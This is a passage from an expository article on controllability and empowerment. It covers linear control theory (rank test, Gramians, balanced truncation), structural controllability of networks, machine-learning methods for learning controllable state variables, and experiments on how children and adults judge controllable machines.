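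The result may depend heavily on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast it with a 2019 study by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, whose simulated agents tried to keep as many different future views of their neighbours available as possible. Those agents stayed together and aligned. The two studies also used different actions and calculations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors, but it supports Shah and colleagues' view that the choice of sensor matters.

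They themselves chose to keep the heading and leave out each agent's position. They could not have derived this choice by maximizing empowerment. If each component of the state has its own fixed sensor noise, a reading of the full state includes the reading of the heading, so an agent that picked *C* to maximize its empowerment could always do at least as well by keeping the full state.

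## Controllability and model reduction in control theory

An engineer may have a chemical plant model with thousands of variables but need one with ten. Control theory, the mathematical study of how inputs steer a system, provides a test of whether inputs can steer every variable, a measure of how much effort this takes, and a standard method for replacing many variables with a few.

### The rank test

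Much of the theory concerns linear systems, which have the form

*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*), *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*).

The vector *x* lists the state variables, *u* the inputs, and *y* the outputs, which are the quantities someone measures or cares about. The matrix *A* describes how the state variables influence one another, *B* how the inputs affect them, and *C* how the outputs depend on the state. Few real systems are exactly linear, but many are nearly linear around an equilibrium. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) gives the example of a stick balanced on a palm, whose motion a linear model describes well while the stick is almost upright.

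A system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. Rudolf Kalman's rank test checks this for a linear system with *n* variables. If the system starts at rest, with every variable at zero, its state after *n* steps is

*Bu*(*n* − 1) + *ABu*(*n* − 2) + … + *A*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*Bu*(0).

The states that the inputs can produce are therefore exactly the combinations of the columns of *B*, *AB*, …, *A*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*B*. The system is controllable if *n* of these columns are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others.

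Suppose a single input *u* acts on two variables. At each step, *x*<sub>1</sub> becomes 0.9*x*<sub>1</sub> + *u*, and *x*<sub>2</sub> becomes 0.5*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.1*u*. The two columns of the controllability matrix are (1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.05). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the system is controllable. For example, an input of −25 followed by one of 22.5 takes the system from rest to *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1.

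If *x*<sub>2</sub> kept 0.9 of its value at each step, as *x*<sub>1</sub> does, the system would fail the controllability test. Starting from rest, *x*<sub>2</sub> would always be a tenth of *x*<sub>1</sub>, and no input could change that ratio. If *x*<sub>2</sub> kept 0.89, the system would pass again. Moore (1981), in *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, criticized Kalman's theory because an arbitrarily small change in a model can change the number of dimensions that count as controllable.

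### The energy a change requires

The test answers only yes or no. To find out how hard a change is, control theorists calculate its energy, which is the sum of the squared inputs. The controllability Gramian,

*W* = *BB*<sup>T</sup> + *ABB*<sup>T</sup>*A*<sup>T</sup> + *A*<sup>2</sup>*BB*<sup>T</sup>(*A*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>2</sup> + …,

adds up the effects of inputs at every past step. With a long time available, the least energy that takes the system from rest to state *x* is *x*<sup>T</sup>*W*<sup>−1</sup>*x*. If only one variable has a target and the others may end up anywhere, the least energy for a change of one unit is 1 divided by that variable's diagonal entry in *W*.

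In the example, the diagonal entries are 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0.1²/(1 − 0.5²) = 0.0133 for *x*<sub>2</sub>. Bringing *x*<sub>1</sub> to 1 therefore takes 0.19 units of energy, and bringing *x*<sub>2</sub> to 1 takes 75. The table also lists the energy needed when *x*<sub>2</sub> keeps more of its value from one step to the next.

| Share of its value that *x*<sub>2</sub> keeps | Rank test | *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>2</sub> free | *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>1</sub> free | *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 |
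|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Pass | 0.19 | 75 | 142 |
| 0.89 | Pass | 0.19 | 21 | 8,233 |
| 0.9 | Fail | 0.19 | 19 | Impossible |

The second and third systems are almost the same in practice, but the rank test classifies one as controllable and the other as uncontrollable. The energies change smoothly, and they show that moving a variable can take much less energy than moving it independently of another. In the first system, for example, the lowest-energy way to bring *x*<sub>2</sub> to 1 also moves *x*<sub>1</sub> to 13.6.

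These figures depend on the units used for *x*<sub>2</sub>. If someone measures it in units a tenth as large, a change of one new unit takes 0.75 units of energy instead of 75, though the system is the same. Whether *x*<sub>2</sub> is hard to control therefore depends on what size of change matters. A change of 0.1 degrees in a patient's temperature is trivial, while a change of 0.1 in blood pH can be serious.

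Summary scores have the same weakness. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) discusses several ways to reduce the Gramian to one number, including its smallest eigenvalue, which determines the energy needed for a unit change in the hardest direction. In the example, that energy is 142 in the old units and 1.6 in the new ones. An agent can't use such a score to compare a temperature with a pH until it decides how many degrees count as much as one unit of pH.

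### Balanced truncation

Control theory's own method for choosing macro-variables also considers what the agent wants to predict. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* (Rahn, 2001) introduces it with a pendulum that has a half-filled tank of liquid at its end. Someone can twist the pivot and wants to know the pendulum's angle. A complete model would track all the liquid, but most of the sloshing barely affects how the angle responds, so a few variables should be enough.

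It might seem natural to drop the variables that inputs barely move. But a variable that is hard to move may have a large effect on the output, and one that barely affects the output may be so easy to move that its effect adds up. Balanced truncation, which Moore proposed in the 1981 paper, therefore combines the two considerations. It uses a second matrix, the observability Gramian *Q*, which measures how much output each state produces if the system starts there and receives no further input:

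*Q* = *C*<sup>T</sup>*C* + *A*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>T</sup>*CA* + (*A*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>2</sup>*C*<sup>T</sup>*CA*<sup>2</sup> + ….

The method then replaces the original variables with combinations of them, chosen so that both Gramians become the same diagonal matrix. Its diagonal entries, σ<sub>1</sub> ≥ σ<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ σ<sub>*n*</sub>, are the Hankel singular values. Bringing the *i*th combination to 1 takes 1/σ<sub>*i*</sub> units of input energy, and the system then releases σ<sub>*i*</sub> units of output energy as it returns to rest. The engineer keeps the combinations with large values, which are easy to move and have a large effect on the output, and drops the rest.

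The Hankel singular values don't depend on the units of the state variables. If *x*<sub>2</sub> is measured in units a tenth as large, a one-unit change takes a hundredth of the energy but also produces a hundredth of the output energy. More generally, they are the square roots of the eigenvalues of *WQ*, and *Quality of Approximate Balanced Truncation* (2024) describes them as invariants of the system.

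The method also comes with a guarantee. If the engineer keeps *r* combinations of a stable system, the error is at most

2(σ<sub>*r*+1</sub> + … + σ<sub>*n*</sub>).

Here the error is the largest possible ratio of the size of the mistake in the output to the size of the input, where a signal's size is the square root of its energy. *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) credits this bound to Enns, who published it in 1984. For a continuous-time system with one input and one output, the bound is exact when only one value is dropped.

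Suppose the output in the two-variable example is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>. The Hankel singular values are 5.33 and 0.07, so one variable should be enough. Balanced truncation selects *z* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.35*x*<sub>2</sub>, which becomes about 0.895*z* + 1.035*u* at each step, and estimates the output as 1.022*z*. If the input stays at 1, the true output settles at 10.2 and the estimate at 10.1. The error is 0.11, within the bound of 0.14. Ignoring *x*<sub>2</sub> would give an error of 0.2.

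The best variable to keep depends on the output.

| Output | Hankel singular values | Error bound with one variable | Output if the input stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> | 5.33 and 0.07 | 0.14 | 10.2 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> + 100*x*<sub>2</sub> | 16.3 and 2.27 | 4.5 | 30 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0.13 and 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the method drops *x*<sub>1</sub> entirely, although *x*<sub>1</sub> is much easier to move. In the second row, one variable may no longer be enough. The result therefore depends on the units chosen for the outputs instead of those chosen for the state variables. An engineer who cares about both a temperature and a pH still has to decide how to weight them, because balanced truncation doesn't determine the weights.

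The method can also discard something an agent needs to know. A variable that no input affects, such as the weather outside a house, has a Hankel singular value of zero, however strongly it affects the output. Rahn calls such states irrelevant to the relation between input and output, which is correct for a system that starts at rest, because a variable that starts at zero and receives no input stays at zero. But real weather doesn't stay at zero, and a heating system that ignores it will perform badly. Engineers can avoid this by treating the weather as a further input, so that the method counts variables moved by the world as well as those moved by the agent.

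Machine learning researchers have recently used balanced truncation to shrink state space models, which are neural networks that process sequences, such as text or audio, with linear systems inside their layers. In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) calculate the Hankel singular values of these systems early in training and remove the combinations of state variables with small values. Networks shrunk in this way performed better than networks trained at the smaller size from the beginning, and they trained much faster than networks that stayed large.

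The approach assumes that a combination with a small value early in training won't become important later. Chahine and colleagues prove that the values change continuously as the network learns, but they can't prove that the ranking stays the same, though it mostly did in their experiments. They also offer a more cautious version, which removes about 10% of the dimensions at a time, trains briefly, and restores the previous network if performance has fallen.

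### From energy to channel capacity

In a linear system, an agent's empowerment is closely related to the Gramian. Suppose the agent senses every state variable with independent Gaussian noise of variance *s*², and the expected energy of its inputs is at most *E*. If ω<sub>*i*</sub> are the eigenvalues of *W*, its empowerment in bits is

max Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ½ log₂(1 + ω<sub>*i*</sub>*E*<sub>*i*</sub>/*s*²), with the energies *E*<sub>*i*</sub> adding up to at most *E*.

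This is the water-filling problem again. The separate channels are the eigenvectors of the Gramian, and the directions in which the state takes the least energy to move have the highest gains.

In the two-variable example, with noise of variance 1 on both readings, the gains are 5.27 and 0.007. An agent with one unit of energy has 1.32 bits of empowerment and should put all its energy into the first direction, which is almost exactly *x*<sub>1</sub>. The second direction is worth using only if the agent has more than about 142 units. If a better sensor reduces the standard deviation of the noise on *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0.1, this threshold falls to about 1.4 units.

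Changing the units of *x*<sub>2</sub> without changing the sensor makes no difference, because the noise changes by the same factor as the variable. The noise therefore determines what size of change counts, based on what the agent can detect. But an accurate sensor may detect changes that nobody cares about.

*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) derives the link for continuous-time systems, including those with random disturbances. It also studies how capacity depends on the time horizon, which the user of empowerment normally has to choose. Capacity grows in proportion to the horizon when the horizon is very short, and approaches a finite limit over long horizons if the agent has a perfect sensor. In a stable system, the limit is finite because the effects of early actions fade. It is also finite in a system where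 every deviation grows, because the disturbances grow along with the effects of the agent's actions.

Tiomkin and colleagues conclude that the system itself can suggest a natural horizon. In the two-variable example, inputs from the last 20 steps account for about 98.5% of *x*<sub>1</sub>'s entry in the Gramian, so an agent gains little by planning further ahead.

In a linear system with fixed noise, neither the Gramian nor empowerment depends on where the system starts. An agent can use empowerment to identify which combinations of variables it can influence, but not which states to seek. For nonlinear systems, Shah and colleagues recalculate the linear approximation at each step, so empowerment can differ from state to state.

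### Control points in large networks

The rank test needs the strength of every influence in the system, which biologists and social scientists rarely know. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) avoids this problem by using only the pattern of links. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of nonzero strengths passes the rank test. If one choice passes, almost all do, and the only exceptions are strengths that satisfy an exact equation.

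Liu and colleagues asked how many nodes need their own independent input, and called these driver nodes. To find them, one chooses as many links as possible such that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node that no chosen link points to needs its own input. If every node has a chosen link pointing to it, one input is enough. A chain, in which each node influences the next, needs one driver. A star, in which a hub influences three other nodes, needs three, because only one of the hub's links can be chosen.

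Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. Gene regulatory networks needed inputs at 75% to 97% of their nodes, while a network of 77 people in a manufacturing company needed only one driver. Drivers tended not to be the nodes with the most links. When they rewired the networks at random but kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, the number of drivers hardly changed.

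The result for genes seemed to conflict with experiments. Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, pointed out that biologists had turned one type of cell into another by activating five or fewer of about 30,000 genes. Liu and colleagues replied that changing a cell's type is much less demanding than full control, the ability to set every gene's activity to any value. They also warned that the maps of gene regulation were very incomplete, and estimated that with ten times as many links, the share of drivers would fall from 80% to about 11%.

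Their reply uses the star again. If one gene regulates many others, an input to the hub moves them all in fixed proportions, so it can't change the differences between them. Someone who doesn't care about those differences needs to control only the hub. The number of inputs needed therefore depends on the level of description. One input can set the genes' total activity, but setting each gene separately takes almost as many inputs as there are genes.

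### What structural control leaves out

The strongest technical criticism of the 2011 model concerned its treatment of nodes that receive no signal. Such a node keeps its value forever unless the data include a link from the node to itself. In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected that real molecules break down and real neurons return to their resting activity. They proved that if every node has such internal dynamics, one input is enough to make any network structurally controllable.

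In the two-variable example, neither variable influences the other, but a single input can steer both because they decay at different rates. Cowan and colleagues considered this result mathematically true but unreasonable in practice. They took it as a reason to doubt structural controllability as a guide, not as evidence that real networks are easy to control. In their view, the important question is whether a system is almost uncontrollable, so that steering it requires excessively large inputs.

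A single input may also need connections to many nodes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes driver nodes, which need independent signals, from driven nodes, which are all the nodes that receive a signal. When every node has a link to itself, the method of Liu and colleagues can give a single driver whose signal goes to all *n* nodes. Cowan and colleagues show that the signal needs to go only to enough nodes for their influence to spread to the rest.

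An agent that can reach a state may also be unable to stay there. Cowan and colleagues note that an agent can hold no more quantities at chosen values than it has independent inputs. In the two-variable example, a constant input *u* holds *x*<sub>1</sub> at 10*u* and *x*<sub>2</sub> at 0.2*u*, so *x*<sub>1</sub> is always 50 times *x*<sub>2</sub>. The agent can bring the system to *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 for a moment but can't keep it there. Passing the rank test is therefore not enough to show that an agent can maintain a chosen value, as heating a room requires.

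Full control can require too much energy to be possible in practice. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) gives an example with *n* nodes in which the most difficult unit change takes 4<sup>*n*−1</sup> units of energy. A chain in which each node passes on half its value has this property. Ten nodes require about 262,000 units and twenty require about 270 billion, even though a chain of any length passes the rank test when controlled from its first node.

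By 2026, the energy needed for control had become a central concern of this research. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on controlling systems through a small number of variables. Long networks aren't always hard to control, since one node can control a ring of any size with a limited amount of energy if the connection strengths are suitably asymmetric. The survey also describes a 2024 study of brain networks with 90 regions. After isolated regions were removed, every network was structurally controllable from a single region, but the energy required varied by orders of magnitude depending on the region. Controlling a network through a well-chosen tenth of the regions took about as little energy as controlling it through all 90.

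However, calculating the energy needed for control requires the link strengths, which structural control was designed to do without. Liu and Barabási wrote in their review that for most complex systems, researchers could not obtain the map of links, the laws of interaction and the numerical strengths together. For human cells, the available maps covered less than 20% of the possible interactions between proteins. An agent that knows only the pattern of links can therefore tell whether control is possible in principle, but not whether it has enough energy to achieve it.

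Finding the fewest variables to act on can be difficult even with complete knowledge. For full control, Ballotta and colleagues describe a simple method that repeatedly adds the most useful variable. In tests on random networks with up to 100 nodes, it never needed more than two variables, and one was enough in over 99% of cases. The problem is much harder in the worst case if the agent wants to reach only one particular state. Under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can then guarantee a result much better than acting on every variable, even if the agent accepts a small error in the final state.

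## Learning controllable variables from experience

Control theory starts from a list of state variables, but a robot with a camera has only a grid of pixels, which all change when someone switches on a light. Machine learning researchers have tried two main ways for such an agent to find variables by acting. The agent can look for features that it can change one at a time, or it can keep whatever information helps to identify the action it has just taken.

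### Changing one feature at a time

*Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) starts with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called features, and the decoder reconstructs the image from them. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. For example, if an image shows a square on a blank background, the decoder can reconstruct the image equally well from the square's coordinates *x* and *y* or from *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*.

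Bengio and colleagues therefore paired each feature *f*<sub>k</sub> with a policy π<sub>k</sub>, a rule for choosing actions, whose task is to change that feature and leave the others alone. They measure success by selectivity:

sel(*s*, *a*, *k*) = E[ |*f*<sub>k</sub>(*s*′) − *f*<sub>k</sub>(*s*)| / Σ<sub>j</sub> |*f*<sub>j</sub>(*s*′) − *f*<sub>j</sub>(*s*)| ]

Here *s* is the state before action *a*, *s*′ is the state after it, and E is an average over the possible results. Selectivity is 1 if only feature *k* changes, and 0 if only other features change. A longer paper on the method, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), trains the encoder *f*, the decoder *g* and the policies together to minimize the average over states of

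½‖*s* − *g*(*f*(*s*))‖² − λ Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>k</sub>(*a*|*s*) sel(*s*, *a*, *k*).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight of selectivity against it.

Suppose the square moves one cell to the right. If the features are *x* and *y*, only *x* changes, and its selectivity is 1. If they are *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, both change by one, and each has a selectivity of 1/2. The method therefore favors *x* and *y*. If the square could move only diagonally, the method would favor *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, so the features it favors depend on the available actions as well as on the scene.

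The experiments were small. In one, the agent moved a 2 by 2 square around a 12 by 12 grid. The features recovered the square's coordinates, even when up to half of the actions failed or were replaced by random ones. In another, eight actions moved two handwritten digits, and the method found all four coordinates without the reconstruction term. In *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018) extended the method to three-step policies in a simple maze game. They reported that training was unstable and often found only some of the possible changes.

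Scenes with a varying set of objects pose another problem. If feature 3 is the position of the red ball, it has no clear meaning in a room with two red balls or none. Bengio and colleagues link this to the binding problem in neuroscience, the question of how a brain represents several objects without mixing up their properties.

### Predicting the action

The second approach uses an inverse model, which predicts the agent's action from the states before and after it. Suppose a robot arm moves at random in front of a television. The change in the arm's position reveals the action, but the television programme carries no information about the action because the robot neither influences the programme nor responds to it. An encoder trained for this prediction must therefore keep the arm's position but can discard the programme.

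Predicting the action does not require the encoder to discard the programme either, since the full image would predict the action just as well. Training must therefore also favour simpler features. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) does this by adding a forward model, which predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. A forward model alone can collapse, meaning that the encoder makes prediction trivial by giving every image the same features. The inverse model prevents this, because identical features contain no information about the action. The forward model penalises the encoder for keeping anything that moves at random, because random movement is hard to predict. The penalty is smaller for a distractor that moves predictably, such as the hand of a clock.

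Ivashkov and colleagues tested the idea on images of coloured dots, with an encoder that could use up to 64 dimensions. The encoder used four when the agent moved two dots independently, and two when the agent moved one dot and the other moved at random. In another test, the agent could move a triangle but not control its rotation, which was random. A decoder trained on the resulting features drew a blurred blob with no particular orientation.

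On a simulated cube-moving task, planning with these features succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for another method without an inverse model. The other method's own paper reports 74%, so the true advantage may be smaller. These features were less accurate than the other method's about the orientation of a block that the agent could only push. An agent that isn't touching a block can usually identify its own action without knowing which way the block faces.

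Some systems learn from videos without action labels, so they must also infer the actions. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) shows that training such a system to reconstruct the next frame lets information about the background leak into the inferred actions.

### Control-endogenous states

A representation learned by predicting single actions can leave out things the agent controls. For example, an agent might step clockwise or anticlockwise at random around a circular corridor of nine rooms. An encoder could label the rooms A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C in clockwise order. A step from A to B is always clockwise and a step from A to C is always anticlockwise, so three labels are enough to predict every action perfectly. But the agent can't tell from the label A which of the three A rooms it is in.

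Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, solve this by predicting the first action from observations *k* steps apart, for many values of *k*. The loss is

−log P(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *f*(*x*<sub>t</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>t+k</sub>); *k*),

where *x*<sub>t</sub> is the observation at time *t*. An agent that goes from room 1 to room 5 in four steps must have started clockwise. If it ends in room 8 instead, the chance that it started clockwise is only one in four. Rooms 5 and 8 had the same label before, but the encoder now has to separate them.

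AC-State selects the encoder with the fewest states among those that predict equally well. Lamb and colleagues call the result the control-endogenous state, which they define as containing what the agent can control and anything that affects its control, such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. They define everything else as exogenous.

The method provably finds this state under several assumptions. The control-endogenous part must have finitely many states, change deterministically, and allow the agent to get from any state to any other. The exogenous part may change in complicated ways, but it must not interact with the control-endogenous part. The agent must explore thoroughly and choose its actions without regard to the exogenous part.

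In one test, a real robot arm moved among nine positions, surrounded by a television, flashing lights and people walking past. From 14,000 samples collected over six hours, AC-State recovered the nine positions and ignored the distractions. A one-step inverse model merged three positions that were far apart. In another test, the agent's maze appeared alongside eight mazes with other agents in them. AC-State isolated the agent's own position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples.

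In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found an error in the proof by Lamb and colleagues, which assumed that *k* never needs to exceed *D*, the greatest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. In a counterexample with four states, the agent repeatedly chooses between a loop of two steps and a loop of three. Here *D* is 3, but four is the smallest number of steps after which the agent could be at either the only stop on the short loop or the last stop on the long one. With *k* limited to 3, the encoder can merge these two stops, even though the agent can choose between them.

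Levine and colleagues prove that 2*D*² + *D* steps are enough, or 21 in this example, unless the system is periodic, meaning that each state can recur only at multiples of some fixed interval. In a periodic system, there may be no number of steps that is enough. They fix both problems by using the larger limit and adding a forward model, which forces the learned states to have predictable successors.

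### Setting the uncontrollable part aside

An agent can also store the uncontrollable part separately instead of discarding it. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides 192 features into 128 that should depend on the agent's actions and 64 that shouldn't. Training encourages features in the first group from which an inverse model can predict the action, and penalizes the second group when another inverse model can predict the action from it. The agent plans with only the first group.

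Byrd and colleagues compared this model with one that has no inverse model and with the one from Ivashkov and colleagues. The table gives success rates for moving a simulated arm to a target and for pushing a T-shaped block into place. The distractors were coloured rectangles at the edges of the image.

| Task | No inverse model | Inverse model | Inverse model and separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
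| Arm, no distractors | 86% | 66% | 61% |
| Arm, two distractors | 7% | 10% | 48% |
| Block, no distractors | 96% | 83% | 78% |
| Block, two distractors | 1% | 86% | 87% |

As the number of distractors grew, success on the block task fell to 57% with separate groups and to 27% with the inverse model alone. Separating the groups can therefore help a lot in cluttered scenes, although the distracting rectangles had no bearing on the task, so ignoring them was always right. In clean scenes, the two models that include an inverse model do worse than the simplest model on the arm and block tasks, but better at moving a cube and finding a way between two rooms.

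### The umbrella

Ignoring what one can't control is often a mistake. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, carrying an umbrella lowers comfort by 2 points, and getting soaked lowers it by 10.

| Policy | Rain (30%) | No rain (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Never take it | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Take it only if it is raining | −2 | 0 | −0.6 |

The agent controls whether it has the umbrella but not whether it rains. If it models only what it controls, its best policy is to take the umbrella every day, which averages −2. An agent that also looks out of the window averages −0.6.

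Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, showed that inverse models cause this failure in practice. In their game, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit, which it cannot control. Features learned with an inverse model recorded the fruit's position poorly. Agents that used these features learned more slowly and scored lower, especially when the background was cluttered. They warn that a self-driving car with such features might ignore a red light.

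They also prove that training the features to also predict the current reward doesn't solve the problem. While the agent is still indoors, it is equally comfortable whether or not it is raining outside, so the encoder can predict its current comfort without recording the rain.

The rule therefore needs a second part. An agent should model what its actions change and also what changes the value of its actions. Rain and a barometer that predicts it both meet the second condition, although the agent controls neither. This condition depends on the agent's goals, as utility-based grouping does. If getting wet lost the agent only 1 point, leaving the umbrella at home would be best in any weather, and an agent that knew this could ignore the rain when deciding whether to take the umbrella.

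An agent that is still learning may need more detail than the best policy uses. Rakelly and colleagues distinguish features that can express the best policy from features that preserve the value of every action. Only the second kind guarantees that Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, will find the best policy. Features that predict the future as well as possible preserve action values for every goal, but they also keep every detail that is predictable but irrelevant. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller set of features would work for all goals.

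Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, divide variables into three kinds: those the agent controls, those outside its control that affect the ones it controls, and the rest. They prove that features learned by maximizing empowerment can ignore the third kind. Rain belongs to the second kind if the agent's state includes how wet its clothes are, because rain then changes what the umbrella does. The falling fruit belongs to the third kind because it never affects the paddle. The fruit matters only because the agent wants to catch it, so a variable can be relevant to a decision even if it has no effect on what the agent controls.

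Even the second kind isn't guaranteed to be kept. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that their features capture everything relevant to control, but the proof assumes that the relevant variables change deterministically and that any two of their states can be reached from a common starting point in the same number of steps. If those variables include weather that the agent can't influence, both paths would end in the same weather, so the assumptions can't hold if the weather varies. Lamb and colleagues' definition would also include rain that affects the agent's control, but their proof doesn't cover weather that changes at random.

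The features an inverse model learns also depend on how the agent behaves while collecting data. If the agent already takes an umbrella on rainy days, rain helps to predict its actions, so encoding the weather can improve the model's predictions. The same would be true of a television if the agent moved in time with its music. Bastankhah and colleagues found that AC-State's features depend on irrelevant noise if the policy that collects the data responds to that noise. Features learned from a skilled person's actions could therefore include both what the person rightly pays attention to and irrelevant things the person responds to out of superstition.

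### Variables that don't move separately

Methods that learn independently controllable features assume that the agent can change one thing at a time. Suppose the only diet available to it raises LDL and HDL cholesterol by equal amounts. The two levels each have a selectivity of 1/2 if they are used as the features, while their total and difference would score 1 and 0. Both pairs sum to 1, so selectivity gives no reason to prefer the separate levels. The total is also enough for an inverse model to identify the action. If the agent later discovers a diet that raises HDL alone, the total becomes an ambiguous predictor of heart disease, and the encoder may not have kept the difference.

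Other variables are distinct but can't take every combination of values. Cohen's example is a robot that arranges dominoes and then pushes one. Each domino can end up standing or flat, but in a closely spaced row, a domino that falls towards the next one knocks it over. An encoder that treats every combination as possible will represent outcomes that never occur. Thomas and colleagues suspected that their independence requirement was too strict.

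Cohen offers a different test of whether an action is a clean intervention on a learned variable. A mechanism is a rule that predicts one variable from others and still holds after many other actions. In a row of five dominoes, one mechanism is that domino 3 falls if domino 2 does, which is still true if the robot removes domino 5. An action is a clean, or "surgical", intervention if it replaces exactly one mechanism with a new one that is stable in the same way, and leaves the others intact.

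Suppose the robot puts a barrier between dominoes 2 and 3 and then pushes domino 1. Dominoes 3, 4 and 5 stay up. If we apply the selectivity formula to the difference the barrier makes to the final positions, domino 3 scores only 1/3. The intervention is clean by Cohen's test because it changes only the mechanism for domino 3, and domino 4 would still fall if domino 3 did. Selectivity penalizes an action for its downstream effects, but Cohen's test does not. An agent that wants to use causes to produce distant effects needs to allow for these downstream effects.

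Cohen shows that in models built from ordinary causal equations, clean interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. An agent could check both properties by experiment. It should also check that its model is accurate, which for Cohen means passing the test of consistency of interventions, with the learned encoder as the coarse-graining. Ivashkov and colleagues found that their dot model nearly passed this test over five steps. But a collapsed encoder would pass perfectly, as a constant variable does, so the agent also needs evidence that its variables distinguish the effects of its actions.

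Cohen's framework defines success but doesn't include a learning method, and Cohen notes that some systems may have no useful description of this kind.

### Actions the agent hasn't found

A variable may look uncontrollable only because the agent hasn't yet found the right action. Suppose a door has a lock with 1,000 combinations, one of which opens it. An agent that has tried 100 of them has a 90% chance of not having opened the door, in which case it would seem from its data that nothing it does affects the door.

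Lamb and colleagues built a maze in which a third of the actions sent the agent back to the start. The chance of taking 20 random steps without a reset is (2/3)<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.03%. With 25,000 samples, random exploration reached at most a quarter of the maze. A second agent used the states it had learned so far to plan routes to rarely visited places, and explored the whole maze with the same number of samples.

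This kind of exploration works only if the encoder records the relevant variable. If it has discarded the state of the door, the agent can't count "door open" as a rare state or set it as a goal. The same problem arises when an agent gains new abilities. Giving the triangle-moving agent a way to rotate the triangle would require retraining the encoder, because its features no longer include orientation. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method can lose information needed for later tasks, but consider this "a feature rather than a bug". It can be a drawback for an agent that will later learn new actions. Such an agent could keep apparently uncontrollable variables in a separate group, as Byrd and colleagues do, and test from time to time whether its newer actions affect them.

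## Whether variables chosen this way match human concepts

People also learn by acting on things, so their concepts may have the same origin as the features of an agent trained to find what it controls. If so, a machine that chose its variables this way would probably choose many that people recognize. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea with adults, children and infants.

### The star machines

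In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed three machines to 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Each machine had a big, a medium and a small slot, and a star dropped into a slot came out as another star. The first machine, which the researchers call controllable, gave a star of the same size from every slot. In the second, which they call both controllable and variable, the size of the slot determined the size of the star. In the third, which they call variable, the size of the star was random.

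The table gives each machine's empowerment, with the choice of slot as the action and the size of the star as the outcome.

| Machine | Uncertainty about the size if all slots are used equally | Uncertainty once the slot is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same star from every slot | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Slot size sets star size | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Random star | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

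The first machine is better described as predictable than controllable, because the choice of slot doesn't affect what comes out. It scores no higher on this measure than the random machine.

The participants watched each machine produce nine stars. The researchers then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for an extra-small star. 46% of the children and 81% of the adults correctly chose the new slot on the second machine, compared with 33% expected by chance. When asked to make hats of three sizes, which they had never seen the machines do, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%. When asked to make a dim light bulb, 48% of children and 69% of adults chose correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

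People can therefore apply a controllable relation to new objects, and even transfer it from size to brightness. But these tasks provide little evidence about whether people value control for its own sake. Each task specified a result, such as a small hat, and the second machine was usually the only reliable way to get it, so people had a reason to use that machine even if they didn't value control itself.

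The researchers also asked people which machine they would keep for work (making new things) and which for play. For work, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the second machine, while 31% of children chose the first and 20% the random one. For play, 59% of adults chose the second machine, but children's choices were spread about evenly over the three, with 31% choosing the second. Children therefore showed no preference for empowerment in play, which is the closest this study comes to a situation without a goal.

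The study also tested how participants chose among variables they were given. A narrator commented on whether each star had become bigger, become smaller or stayed the same, so participants didn't have to discover that size was the quantity to watch.

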